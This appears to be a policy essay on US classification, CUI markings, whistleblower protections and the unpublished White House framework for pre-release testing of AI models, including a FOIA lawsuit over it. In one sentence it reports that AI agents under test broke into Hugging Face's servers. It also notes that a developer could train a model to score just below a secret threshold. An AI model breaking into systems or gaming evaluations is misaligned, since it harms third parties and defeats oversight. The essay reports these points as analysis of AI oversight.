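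Despite these restrictions, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, provided they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect them if they give the secret to a newspaper.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has offered more specific protection since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most computationally demanding models to retaliate against certain employees, or to use contracts to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

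- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The company has violated the Act's transparency rules.

The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list disclosures to the press. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

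SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds automated research systems may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer when reporting suspected legal violations to government agencies or managers, but neither law covers disclosures to the press.

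The protected subject matter is also narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A rise in the share of research done by AI would not by itself meet that definition. An employee would have a stronger claim to protection if the internal figures contradicted a materially misleading statement the company had published about catastrophic risk, because the Act prohibits such statements.

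A separate federal law protects staff of companies with federal contracts if they report gross mismanagement, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to members of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, or the company's managers, among others.

European law goes further in protecting disclosure to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the danger to the public is imminent. MacLean's disclosure might have met such a test.

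An American employee who discovered something alarming at an AI company in 2026 would therefore have some protection if she reported it to officials, but little if she took it to a journalist. If she went to officials, what the public learned would depend on what they did with her report. If an agency recorded her evidence in a CUI document, an official who later gave that document to the press might be better protected than she was, provided no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

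## How a marking comes off

An insider who discloses a restricted document without permission may lose their career, so most people who want to read one must wait for the government to lift the restriction. Classification normally has an end date, and anyone can ask for an earlier review. A CUI marking may have none, and only people who already hold the document can ask the agency to remove the marking. But an agency that wants to lift a CUI control can do so in an afternoon, while an appeal over a classified document can take more than ten years.

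### End dates for classified documents

Under Obama's 2009 order, an official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassifying it, based on how long it is likely to stay sensitive. An official who can't identify an earlier date must set it for ten years out, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The main exceptions are for information that would expose a human intelligence source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The classification ends on the chosen date, even if nobody has reviewed the document.

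Records of permanent historical value are also declassified automatically at the end of the year they turn 25. Agencies can exempt information on nine grounds, such as protecting intelligence sources, code systems and war plans still in effect. The grounds become much narrower at 50 years, and an agency needs special permission to keep anything secret beyond 75. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials from several departments, has to approve the exemptions. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives says it issued an updated list of them in August 2026.

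If an agency classified a study of AI's share of research in October 2026 and set no earlier end date, the classification would last until October 2036, or until October 2051 if the agency chose the longest ordinary term. By either date, the figures would be mainly of historical interest.

Officials also get the dates wrong. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that reviewers inspecting five agencies found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 classified documents, including some improper durations of classification.

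### Asking for an earlier review

Anyone who doesn't want to wait can request a mandatory declassification review. The requester has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, and so must at least know that it exists. ISOO (2026) set out the deadlines in a notice on appeals:

1. The agency has one year to make an initial decision.
2. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which then has 180 days to respond.
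3. If the agency refuses again, or misses either deadline, the requester can appeal to the interagency panel.

The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can send a voting member when the case concerns its own information. The agency that wants to keep the secret therefore has at most one vote. Only the President can overrule the panel, and other agencies must follow its rulings as precedents and correct their classification guides to match.

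The panel often disagrees with agencies about what should stay classified. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals from the public, which involved 33 documents. It declassified 26 of them, 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the classification of the other 7. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, though, so these documents are not a random sample.

The panel is also slow. In 2024 it closed another 44 appeals because they did not meet its requirements or the requester had withdrawn, and it received 34 new ones, which left about 1,200 pending. At that year's rate of 58 appeals closed and 34 received, the panel would need about 50 years to clear the docket. The docket has not shrunk noticeably since then, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) put it at over 1,200 in August 2026.

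In 2024 the panel decided an appeal about American involvement in Laos in 1961 and declassified every page. Judging by its number, 2014-030, the appeal had probably waited about ten years. In March 2026 ISOO announced the release of documents from appeals numbered 2014-107 and 2015-007. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History*, the panel does not take cases in the order they arrive, so requesters have little idea when it will take theirs.

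Agencies cause much of the delay. ISOO acknowledged that more than half of the docket consists of cases in which an agency missed a deadline for an initial response or a final decision. Under its August 2026 reforms, the panel can vote to send these cases back, which gives the agency another year or another 180 days to answer. The agency may well miss the new deadline too. ISOO's plan to settle groups of similar appeals with a single ruling seems more promising.

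### Removing CUI controls

The Code of Federal Regulations requires an agency that designates a document as CUI to mark it with a decontrol date or event "where feasible". Any holder can treat the controls as over from that date without asking the agency. An event must be one that any holder can foresee and verify, such as the publication of a final report.

If an agency finds it infeasible to set an end date for a CUI control, the 2016 rule, which followed a presidential task force's 2009 recommendation for a wider CUI scheme, doesn't supply one. CUI has no equivalent of the ten-year default or the automatic declassification at 25 years that apply to classified information. Without a date, the control continues until the agency publishes the information, the law behind the category stops requiring control, or an official decides to lift it.

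That official works for the agency that designated the information. Someone who holds the document can ask for decontrol, but the section on decontrol sets no deadline for an answer. An outsider can use FOIA or complain to ISOO, which is supposed to consider complaints about the CUI programme from inside and outside the government.

| | Classification | CUI |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Required, with a default of ten years and usually a maximum of 25 | Required "where feasible" |
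| If nobody acts | Ends on its date | Continues if the document has no date |
| Who can ask for removal | Anyone | People who already hold the document |
| Deadline for an answer | One year, then 180 days on appeal | None in the decontrol section |
| Who has the last word | An interagency panel, subject to the President | Normally the designating agency, though ISOO can consider disputes |

Even a successful request may not make a CUI document public. The National Archives states in its registry that decontrol "does not constitute authorization for public release", so a decontrolled report can stay in an agency's files until somebody requests it or the agency decides to publish it. The appeals panel, by contrast, posts the documents it declassifies.

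Agencies must lift CUI controls, if they can, before they transfer old records to the National Archives. If an agency doesn't state on the transfer form that a control continues, archivists may assume it has ended, even if the pages are still marked. The Archivist can also lift controls on transferred records, unless the agency has agreed to other terms. These rules help historians, but agencies never transfer most records and usually transfer the rest many years after writing them.

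### Why old markings stay

Inspectors found FOUO labels on Pentagon forms years after CUI had replaced them. Under the CUI rule, a leftover label is void and does not show that a document needs protection. But an agency can waive the duty to re-mark old files if the work would be excessively burdensome, so the old labels stay on the page, and an official who has never read the rule will probably obey them.

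The same can happen with CUI markings after an agency has lifted the control. When holders re-use or publish the information, they must show that it is no longer controlled, but otherwise they don't have to change their copies. Suppose an office sends 40 other offices its report on a delayed radar, then lifts the control in 2028. An officer who opens one of those copies in 2030 will still see "CUI" at the top and may refuse to share it.

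The officer could ask the originator, if it still exists. The CUI rule requires a document to identify the agency that designated it, but a letterhead is enough. By 2030 the author may have retired and the radar office may have merged with another. Somebody else then has to take responsibility for a decision about a document they didn't write, on a programme they may know little about.

Officials who can remove a CUI marking have little incentive to do so, and a harmful release would hurt them more than a needless restriction. The person who marked the report faced the same risk, as does the official who reviews a classified document. But if no one acts, the classified document eventually reaches its declassification date, while a CUI report with no end date stays restricted.

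Agencies also reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff with declassification as a main duty in fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO. Of these, 539 worked on FOIA requests, 390 on automatic declassification and 97 on mandatory reviews. There are too many old diplomatic cables for people to read, so the State Department has also used AI to help review them, and had covered 450,000 by June 2024. ISOO's report includes no figure for staff who review CUI markings.

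### The office that supervises CUI

An active supervisor could make up for some of these weaknesses by chasing agencies that leave out dates or ignore challenges. ISOO had trouble doing this. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Information Security Oversight Office* (2024), which an accounting firm carried out, covered January 2021 to June 2023, with fieldwork until March 2024. (NARA is the National Archives and Records Administration.) The auditors found that ISOO was not actively performing, or had not fully documented, six of its twelve duties under the CUI rule:

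- It had not convened the council of agencies that advises on CUI since June 2022.
- It had not updated the registry's change log since September 2022.
- It could not document that it approved new categories on time.
- It could not document that it reviewed agencies' own CUI policies on time.
- It had little to show for its guidance on how agencies should inspect themselves.
- It had no evidence that it considered and resolved disputes and complaints on time.

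The last of these matters most for removal, because a holder who has lost an argument with an agency, or an outsider who never got the document, has few other places to complain. The finding concerns missing records, so it does not prove that ISOO neglected complaints, though a complainant could hardly tell missing records from neglect.

ISOO blamed a lack of resources and a June 2022 White House memorandum, which began a review that might lead to a replacement for the CUI order. Some agencies resisted ISOO's oversight while they waited for the result. ISOO expected a new order in 2024, but the review had produced no new policy by the end of that year.

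Many agencies had barely started to apply the programme by then. Half of the 82 that ISOO tracked had finished a CUI policy by the end of fiscal year 2024, almost four years after the deadline. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish its policy at the end of 2029. The National Archives, which runs the programme, expected to finish its own in January 2026.

The auditors also criticised ISOO's supervision of classification. ISOO had stopped visiting agencies to inspect their classification programmes and had no written method for deciding what to check instead. It has since resumed the visits, and all five of its inspections in fiscal year 2024 examined classification programmes. Its annual report describes no comparable inspections of CUI.

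### When CUI is quicker

When an agency is willing to release a document, a CUI marking is easier to remove than a classification. The designating agency can normally lift the control on its own, unless a law requires it to consult others. A classified document that contains several agencies' secrets may have to go to each of them for review, and one slow agency can hold up the rest. The difference is smaller when only one agency has an interest in the document, because that agency can also declassify its own information early.

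Removing a marking quickly matters a great deal for information that goes out of date. Legislators would get more use from a figure on AI research that an agency decontrolled after six months than from one certain to be declassified in 2036. The Pentagon promised to drop the CUI edition of its weapons-testing report after about a year, but people had noticed the missing figures because earlier reports had included them. A new series of AI measurements that had been CUI from the start would have no earlier public figures to compare, so fewer people would know what to complain about.

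An agency that can release a document quickly can also restrict it again, as the testing office did with its old reports. To reclassify reports it had properly declassified and released, the head of the agency would have had to approve each reclassification in writing, find that release would do significant and demonstrable damage, and notify the National Security Advisor and ISOO. Those conditions did not apply to reports that had never been classified.

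Nobody seems to have measured which kind of restriction lasts longer in practice. ISOO counts declassification appeals and the pages that the panel releases, but its annual report does not include how many CUI documents agencies decontrol, how many have an end date, or how long the controls last. The claim that CUI markings are harder to remove than classification therefore rests on the rules and on individual cases. A fair test would follow classified and CUI documents from the same agency and year, and count how many were still restricted after five, ten and 25 years. It could not yet give a full answer, because the CUI rule took effect only in November 2016 and hardly any document has carried the marking for ten years.

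## The unpublished White House framework for testing AI models

An agency can keep an unclassified document from outsiders without any marking by not publishing it. The White House did this in August 2026 with a framework for testing advanced AI models before their release. Officials went over it with selected companies but declined to show it to the public. When a non-profit organisation sued for a copy, the government claimed the whole document was exempt from disclosure, partly on a ground that applies only to classified information.

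This is the closest AI case so far for judging whether unclassified status helps outsiders, but the framework concerns what AI models can do in cyber-attacks, not how far they speed up AI research. Nobody seems to have said that it carries a CUI marking, so the case provides little evidence about how well the CUI rule works.

### What the executive order classified

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it deals with protecting computer systems from AI-enabled attacks. Hickok (2026), who criticized the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that it was "on its face" a cybersecurity measure. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to produce two things.

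One was a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials would also use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would make the determination.

The other was a voluntary framework that would let an AI developer:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
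- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it
- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. Axios and the organisation that later sued both took the threshold to be classified too, which is reasonable because that process produces the threshold. The order does not label the framework classified or require anyone to publish it.

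There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a published list of dangerous cyber skills might help an attacker decide what to look for. The framework's rules, such as how many days the government may hold a model and which offices review it, seem much less sensitive, because knowing them would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

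The order allows officials to share the classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it has no similar provision for the framework. On paper, a university researcher with a clearance therefore has a more explicit route to the assessments than to the framework.

### A finished framework with invited readers

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

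The official did not quite say that the framework itself was unclassified, but the remark makes little sense otherwise.

The next day, White House staff went over the framework with more than a dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the three that had seen the draft. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies in the process, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Companies that weren't invited received no official information. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

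Some of the contents leaked anyway. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the later lawsuit, collects press accounts that relied partly on sources who had received briefings about the White House meetings. According to those accounts:

- The framework covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, and leaves out open-source models.
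- During the 30-day review, the developer restricts its own employees' access to the model.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is in charge.

The framework apparently does not define "advanced capabilities" or "risk to national security" clearly. If so, that is a serious weakness that outside readers could have pointed out had it been published. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried in June that the order was vague about how models would be chosen, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Two months later, he and other outside analysts had only second-hand accounts to judge whether officials had fixed the problem.

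### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for release

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In the lawsuit, the government added that it drew up the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had given it.

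Both are good reasons for withholding some information, but neither explains why the public can't see the length of a review, the duties of participating companies or the programme's legal authority.

The most persuasive criticism came in a letter of 9 September from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, and included POGO, which had fought the Pentagon over its weapons-testing reports.

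The letter also argued that if only the largest AI companies know the rules, they can plan their releases around them and influence how officials revise them, while smaller companies have to guess. Smaller and open-source developers had raised similar worries about competition in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The exclusion of open-source models may ease the burden on some of these developers, but it doesn't help start-ups with closed models.

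Congress was not much better informed. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its specific criteria for evaluating models on the eve of the August meeting. They also questioned the grounds for earlier export restrictions on Anthropic, and said that Americans and AI companies needed clear, transparent rules instead of changing ad hoc instructions. The criteria probably overlapped with the classified tests, but officials could still have answered in a classified briefing and could have sent the framework separately.

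Secrecy would matter less if companies could ignore the framework. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and the White House said in June that it was not overseeing all new models. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two of its models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of new models to partners the government had vetted.

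The Commerce Department used a separate legal power against Anthropic, so its action does not make the framework compulsory. Still, after that, a company may not feel free to decline an invitation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a national security risk in a model.

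The White House has been more open about another voluntary arrangement, its accord with six companies on AI controls. In December it published deadlines for them to hire outside auditors and set minimum standards for their internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those commitments concern how the companies supervise their own systems, so they reveal nothing about government tests. But they show that officials can publish the terms of a voluntary deal while withholding the technical details.

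### The request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed FOIA requests on 7 August with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate on repairing software flaws.

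In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the agencies to explain anything they withheld and, if they could not separate the exempt parts of a document from the rest, to say how much of it was exempt. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The cyber director's office said on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days to respond because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the Commerce Department did not acknowledge the requests within ten days, and the science office asked for its copy to be sent another way. The cyber director's office had proposed its first FOIA regulations in March. The proposal, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026), affirmed a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public".

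Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and release the records by 30 September. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. GOLD EAGLE depends on the law's liability protections, so Congress was deciding whether to prolong a programme whose terms the public had not seen.

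Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues more broadly that a copy of the framework obtained after two years of litigation would describe decisions that nobody could still influence. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, and officials may apply the framework to each covered model. This gives Protect Democracy a stronger reason to seek a quick release than most FOIA requesters have.

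The complaint also compares the government with the AI industry. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and two independent organisations had published their own analysis. The evaluators who studied that failure could not tell whether the government's review tests for it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since an account of a past incident is less sensitive than a test that future models must pass. But officials could say they test for a type of failure without revealing how they do it.

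The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE gave to AI companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

### Thirty records, all withheld

The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, describes the reply letter and the attached index, which lists each record and the government's grounds for withholding it.

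| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have a model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3, 4 (company confidences) |

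The government's claim looks strongest for the draft order. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers, the kind of exchange Exemption 5 protects. But the government also offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Unless a better document exists, the public has only the signed order, which names no statute that specifically authorises either programme.

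The case for keeping company information confidential is also fairly strong. Businesses commonly keep their customer lists private, and a list of partners with early access to a powerful model might reveal whom the developer sells to. An attacker might also use the list to work out where to look for a copy of the model. But early access is a valuable favour from the government, and the public cannot check who receives it or why.

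The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore already clearing partners for early access before they had finished the rules for choosing them, a sequence the White House had not explained.

The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies found none, or they recorded the terms in documents that their searches missed.

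The grounds for withholding the framework itself are more doubtful. The White House had announced that the framework was complete, which makes it hard to call the document deliberative under Exemption 5. The government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But officials had reviewed the framework with outside companies, and a court might find that this weakens the privilege claim.

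For Exemption 3, the government relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The government wrote the framework as a set of rules for companies, so the law seems a poor fit, except perhaps for a passage based on what a company reported.

### Whether the framework was classified

The Exemption 1 claim is the hardest to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. The discrepancy has at least three possible explanations.

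**Perhaps only part of the framework is classified.** The text may include the coverage threshold or a description of the tests. The official could then have been right about most of the document. Classifiers normally have to mark which portions are secret, so the government should be able to identify the rest and would have to release it unless another exemption applied. But the cyber director's office said it could not reasonably separate anything for release.

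An official may have classified the framework after the companies discussed it, at some point before 30 October. Agencies can classify a document even after someone has requested it.

The framework may have been classified from the start, and the official may have spoken loosely. In that case, everyone who saw the text at the August meeting would have needed a clearance and a need to know. The government also claims Exemption 1 for the 28 messages to AI laboratories, most of them e-mails, and officials cannot lawfully send classified information by ordinary e-mail. This explanation isn't impossible, since some AI companies employ people with clearances.

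The remark and the company briefings make it unlikely that the whole document was classified in early August. The date of classification or the name of the official who made the decision would largely settle the matter, but Bot Mutiny's account of the index includes neither. It does quote the letter's claim that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase falls between the "serious" damage of Secret and the "exceptionally grave" damage of Top Secret. The wording may just be careless, but a judge could reasonably ask which level the government meant.

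Both of the likelier explanations count against the idea that unclassified status protects outside scrutiny. If an official classified the framework after August, its unclassified status had given outsiders a right to request it, but they lost that right before they could use it. If only a few lines are classified, those lines have so far helped to keep seven pages withheld.

The courts could still change this. A judge can read withheld records in private and could review these seven pages quickly. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims when it published its account on 6 November. Protect Democracy is also better placed than most requesters because it has its own lawyers and knew exactly which document to ask for.

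Marking the framework as CUI might have left outsiders slightly better off than they were in August. An official would have had to name a registry category, and critics could have disputed that choice. Because the White House left the framework unpublished instead, it did not have to name a category, describe a harm or set an end date until somebody sued.

### The testing centre that stopped publishing

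The White House also restricted the publication of government evaluations of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before their release and had published reports on what they could do and how they compared. In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing these assessments while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

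The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman gave no specific reason for the halt. She said that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together. People familiar with the matter described a struggle over who would control model testing, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Analysts expected security agencies to share less with the public and other researchers than a civilian body had.

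National security could justify holding back some of the reports, since an evaluation that explained how a model broke into a particular type of system might well help an attacker. But the instruction covered the centre's model assessments in general, whether or not they contained anything dangerous.

The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. They finished the framework by 1 August, but the centre was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology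 industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. They noticed because the centre had published reports before, just as readers of the Pentagon's weapons-testing reports noticed when familiar figures disappeared.

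An instruction to staff was enough to stop publication of the evaluations, without any official having to classify or mark them. The instruction had no published end date, no procedure for outsiders to challenge it and no requirement to describe any harm. The evaluations are still agency records, so anyone can request them under FOIA, but the government could claim the same exemptions it claimed for the framework.

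Congress may soon press harder for the framework and the evaluations. Democrats will take control in January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, and their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena both. Kirsten Davies, formerly the Pentagon's chief information officer, has replaced Cairncross and will have to decide how her office responds. If she maintains that the framework is classified, committee aides will need clearances to read it, even though company staff discussed it at the White House in August.

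## Applying the controls to measures of AI research acceleration

In September 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure comes from a prototype index that uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records.

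Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly. Suppose it instead sends the next one, a hypothetical 41% for February 2027, to a federal office in a short report. The report also breaks the figure down by type of research and explains how the company rated the work.

Readers would need that explanation, because a share of research is not a measure of speed. If AI did a share s of the work in no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is 1.35 times for 26% and 1.69 times for 41%. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because work that is done quickly can still have to wait for slower steps. Anthropic has found that human code review now delays the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

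### Who could see the 41%

The office could leave the report unmarked, mark it CUI with no dissemination limit, or mark it CUI and FEDCON. Congress could also put such reports in a category exempt from FOIA, as it did with SSI. Or an official could classify the report as Secret, though the official would have a hard time describing how a percentage could damage national security.

| | No control | CUI, no limit | CUI, FEDCON | Exempt by statute | Secret |
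|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff | Yes | Yes, for official work | Not by definition | Through a committee, if the statute follows the SSI model | With a clearance and a need to know |
| GAO | Yes | Yes, for an audit | Not by definition, but it has its own right to agency records | Yes, unless the statute says otherwise | With a clearance and a need to know |
| State regulator | Yes | Yes, for official work | No | Only if the statute allows it | Rarely |
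| Contracted evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the contract requires it | If the statute lets contractors see it | With a clearance and a need to know |
| Independent academic | On request | Through FOIA, or by invitation | Through FOIA | No | Very rarely |
| Public | On request | Through FOIA | Through FOIA | No | No |

Under FEDCON, the evaluator can see the report, but the committee that funds the evaluator's work cannot. Even a rival AI company could get the report if it needed it for a federal contract. GAO should still get a copy because the CUI regulation does not override statutory requirements, but an official who reads only the marking may not know that.

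FOIA applies the same way to the unmarked report and both CUI versions. The main obstacle to release would be the exemption for confidential commercial information. Anthropic could hardly argue that it customarily keeps the headline figure private after publishing the previous one. It would have a better argument for the breakdown, and for the headline figure too if it stopped publishing it for a few years. A promise of confidentiality from the office would also help its case.

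### Who could publish it or contest the marking

| | No control | CUI, no limit | CUI, FEDCON | Exempt by statute | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff | Yes | Probably, at some cost to relations with the office | Only if they obtain it | As the statute allows | No |
| GAO | Yes | Not in practice | Not in practice | Not in practice | No |
| State regulator | Yes | As its agreement allows | No copy | As the statute allows | No |
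| Contracted evaluator | As its contract allows | With the office's permission | With the office's permission | With the office's permission, if the statute allows | No |
| Independent academic | Yes | Yes, if it came through FOIA | Yes, if it came through FOIA | No copy | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes, if it came through FOIA | Yes, if it came through FOIA | No copy | No copy |

Congressional staff have more freedom than the CUI marking suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't require Congress or GAO to sign the agreements that bind other outsiders to the CUI rule, so a committee that read the 41% figure aloud at a hearing would probably not break the rule.

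An unmarked report leaves nothing to contest. In the other cases, the right to object depends mostly on who already has the document.

| | CUI, no limit | CUI, FEDCON | Exempt by statute | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff and GAO | Yes, as holders | Only by pressing the office from outside | As the statute allows, though Congress can amend it | Yes, as holders or by requesting a review |
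| State regulator | Yes, as a holder | Only by a FOIA request | As the statute allows | By requesting a review |
| Contracted evaluator | Yes, as a holder | Yes, as a holder | As the statute allows | Yes, as a holder or by requesting a review |
| Independent academic and public | Only by a FOIA request | Only by a FOIA request | By a lawsuit with poor prospects | By requesting a review |

Under FEDCON, the contracted evaluator is the only outsider who can use the challenge procedure, and it depends on the office for its next contract. A FOIA request can at most get one requester a copy, and it doesn't remove the marking.

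### The company's own copy

All of these tables concern the government's copy. A marking binds the government and the people who accept its terms, so Anthropic could mark its own copy "confidential", send the report to the office and publish the 41% the same day. It could also show the underlying records to any evaluator it chose. Classifying the office's copy would not by itself change this.

If the office contracted with Anthropic to compile the index, the result could be CUI even on the company's own computers, because CUI includes information that a company creates for the government. Evaluators whom Anthropic invites can publish whatever Anthropic agrees to, but if the office hires the same people to do the same study, it can mark their findings as CUI before anyone outside has read them.

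The other exception is laws on what companies themselves may share. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic restrict two models, without needing to mark a document.

A marking might still discourage Anthropic from publishing its own figure. Once the government has the number, the company could conveniently tell journalists that it has reported the figure to the proper authorities instead of disclosing it. Its lawyers may also prefer not to publish a figure that a federal office treats as sensitive, even though the company is free to do so.

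A FEDCON marking would hide the most when no uncontrolled copy of the information exists. If five companies reported to the office, it could calculate an industry average that none of them could calculate alone. That average would be more useful to a legislator than one company's figure and less useful to a rival, but the marking could keep it from nearly everyone outside the executive branch.

### The same exercise for a training method

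Suppose the report has an appendix describing a training method that makes Claude much better at running experiments, with enough detail for another laboratory to copy the method. Anthropic could still publish the appendix, but nobody else could safely do so under any of the five regimes, because trade secret law protects the method however the appendix is marked.

| | Who could see the method | Who could contest the restriction |
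|---|---|---|
| No control | Congress, GAO and others whom the law allows officials to show it to | A FOIA requester, who would probably lose |
| CUI, no limit | The same people, with a clearer warning on the page | Holders, or a FOIA requester who would probably lose |
| CUI, FEDCON | Officials, and contractors who need it | Contractors who hold it, or a FOIA requester who would probably lose |
| Exempt by statute | Whoever the statute admits | Whoever the statute allows |
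| Secret | Cleared people with a need to know | Holders, and anyone who requests a review |

The case for control is much stronger here because a rival could save months of work by copying the method, and no official could undo the disclosure. An official could probably also describe a harm to national security, which makes classification more plausible than for the percentage, provided the government owns or controls the information.

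But a marking would do little to protect the method. Anthropic's engineers would keep using it without clearances on the company's own systems, so the government would be guarding only one of many copies. The office could reduce the risk more by sending someone to read the appendix at the company instead of taking a copy.

Measurements are also harder to separate from methods than my example suggests. An analysis of which bottlenecks still slow a laboratory down would show Congress whether the acceleration is likely to continue, but it would also show a rival which problems to work on next.

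### Whether companies need a promise of confidentiality

The best argument for an intermediate control is that without one, the office might receive no reports, and a report that only officials and a few committees can read is better than none. Where reporting is voluntary, a company can withhold figures that it expects to become public. It may worry about rivals, regulators or investors. Anthropic, for example, is preparing to sell shares to the public.

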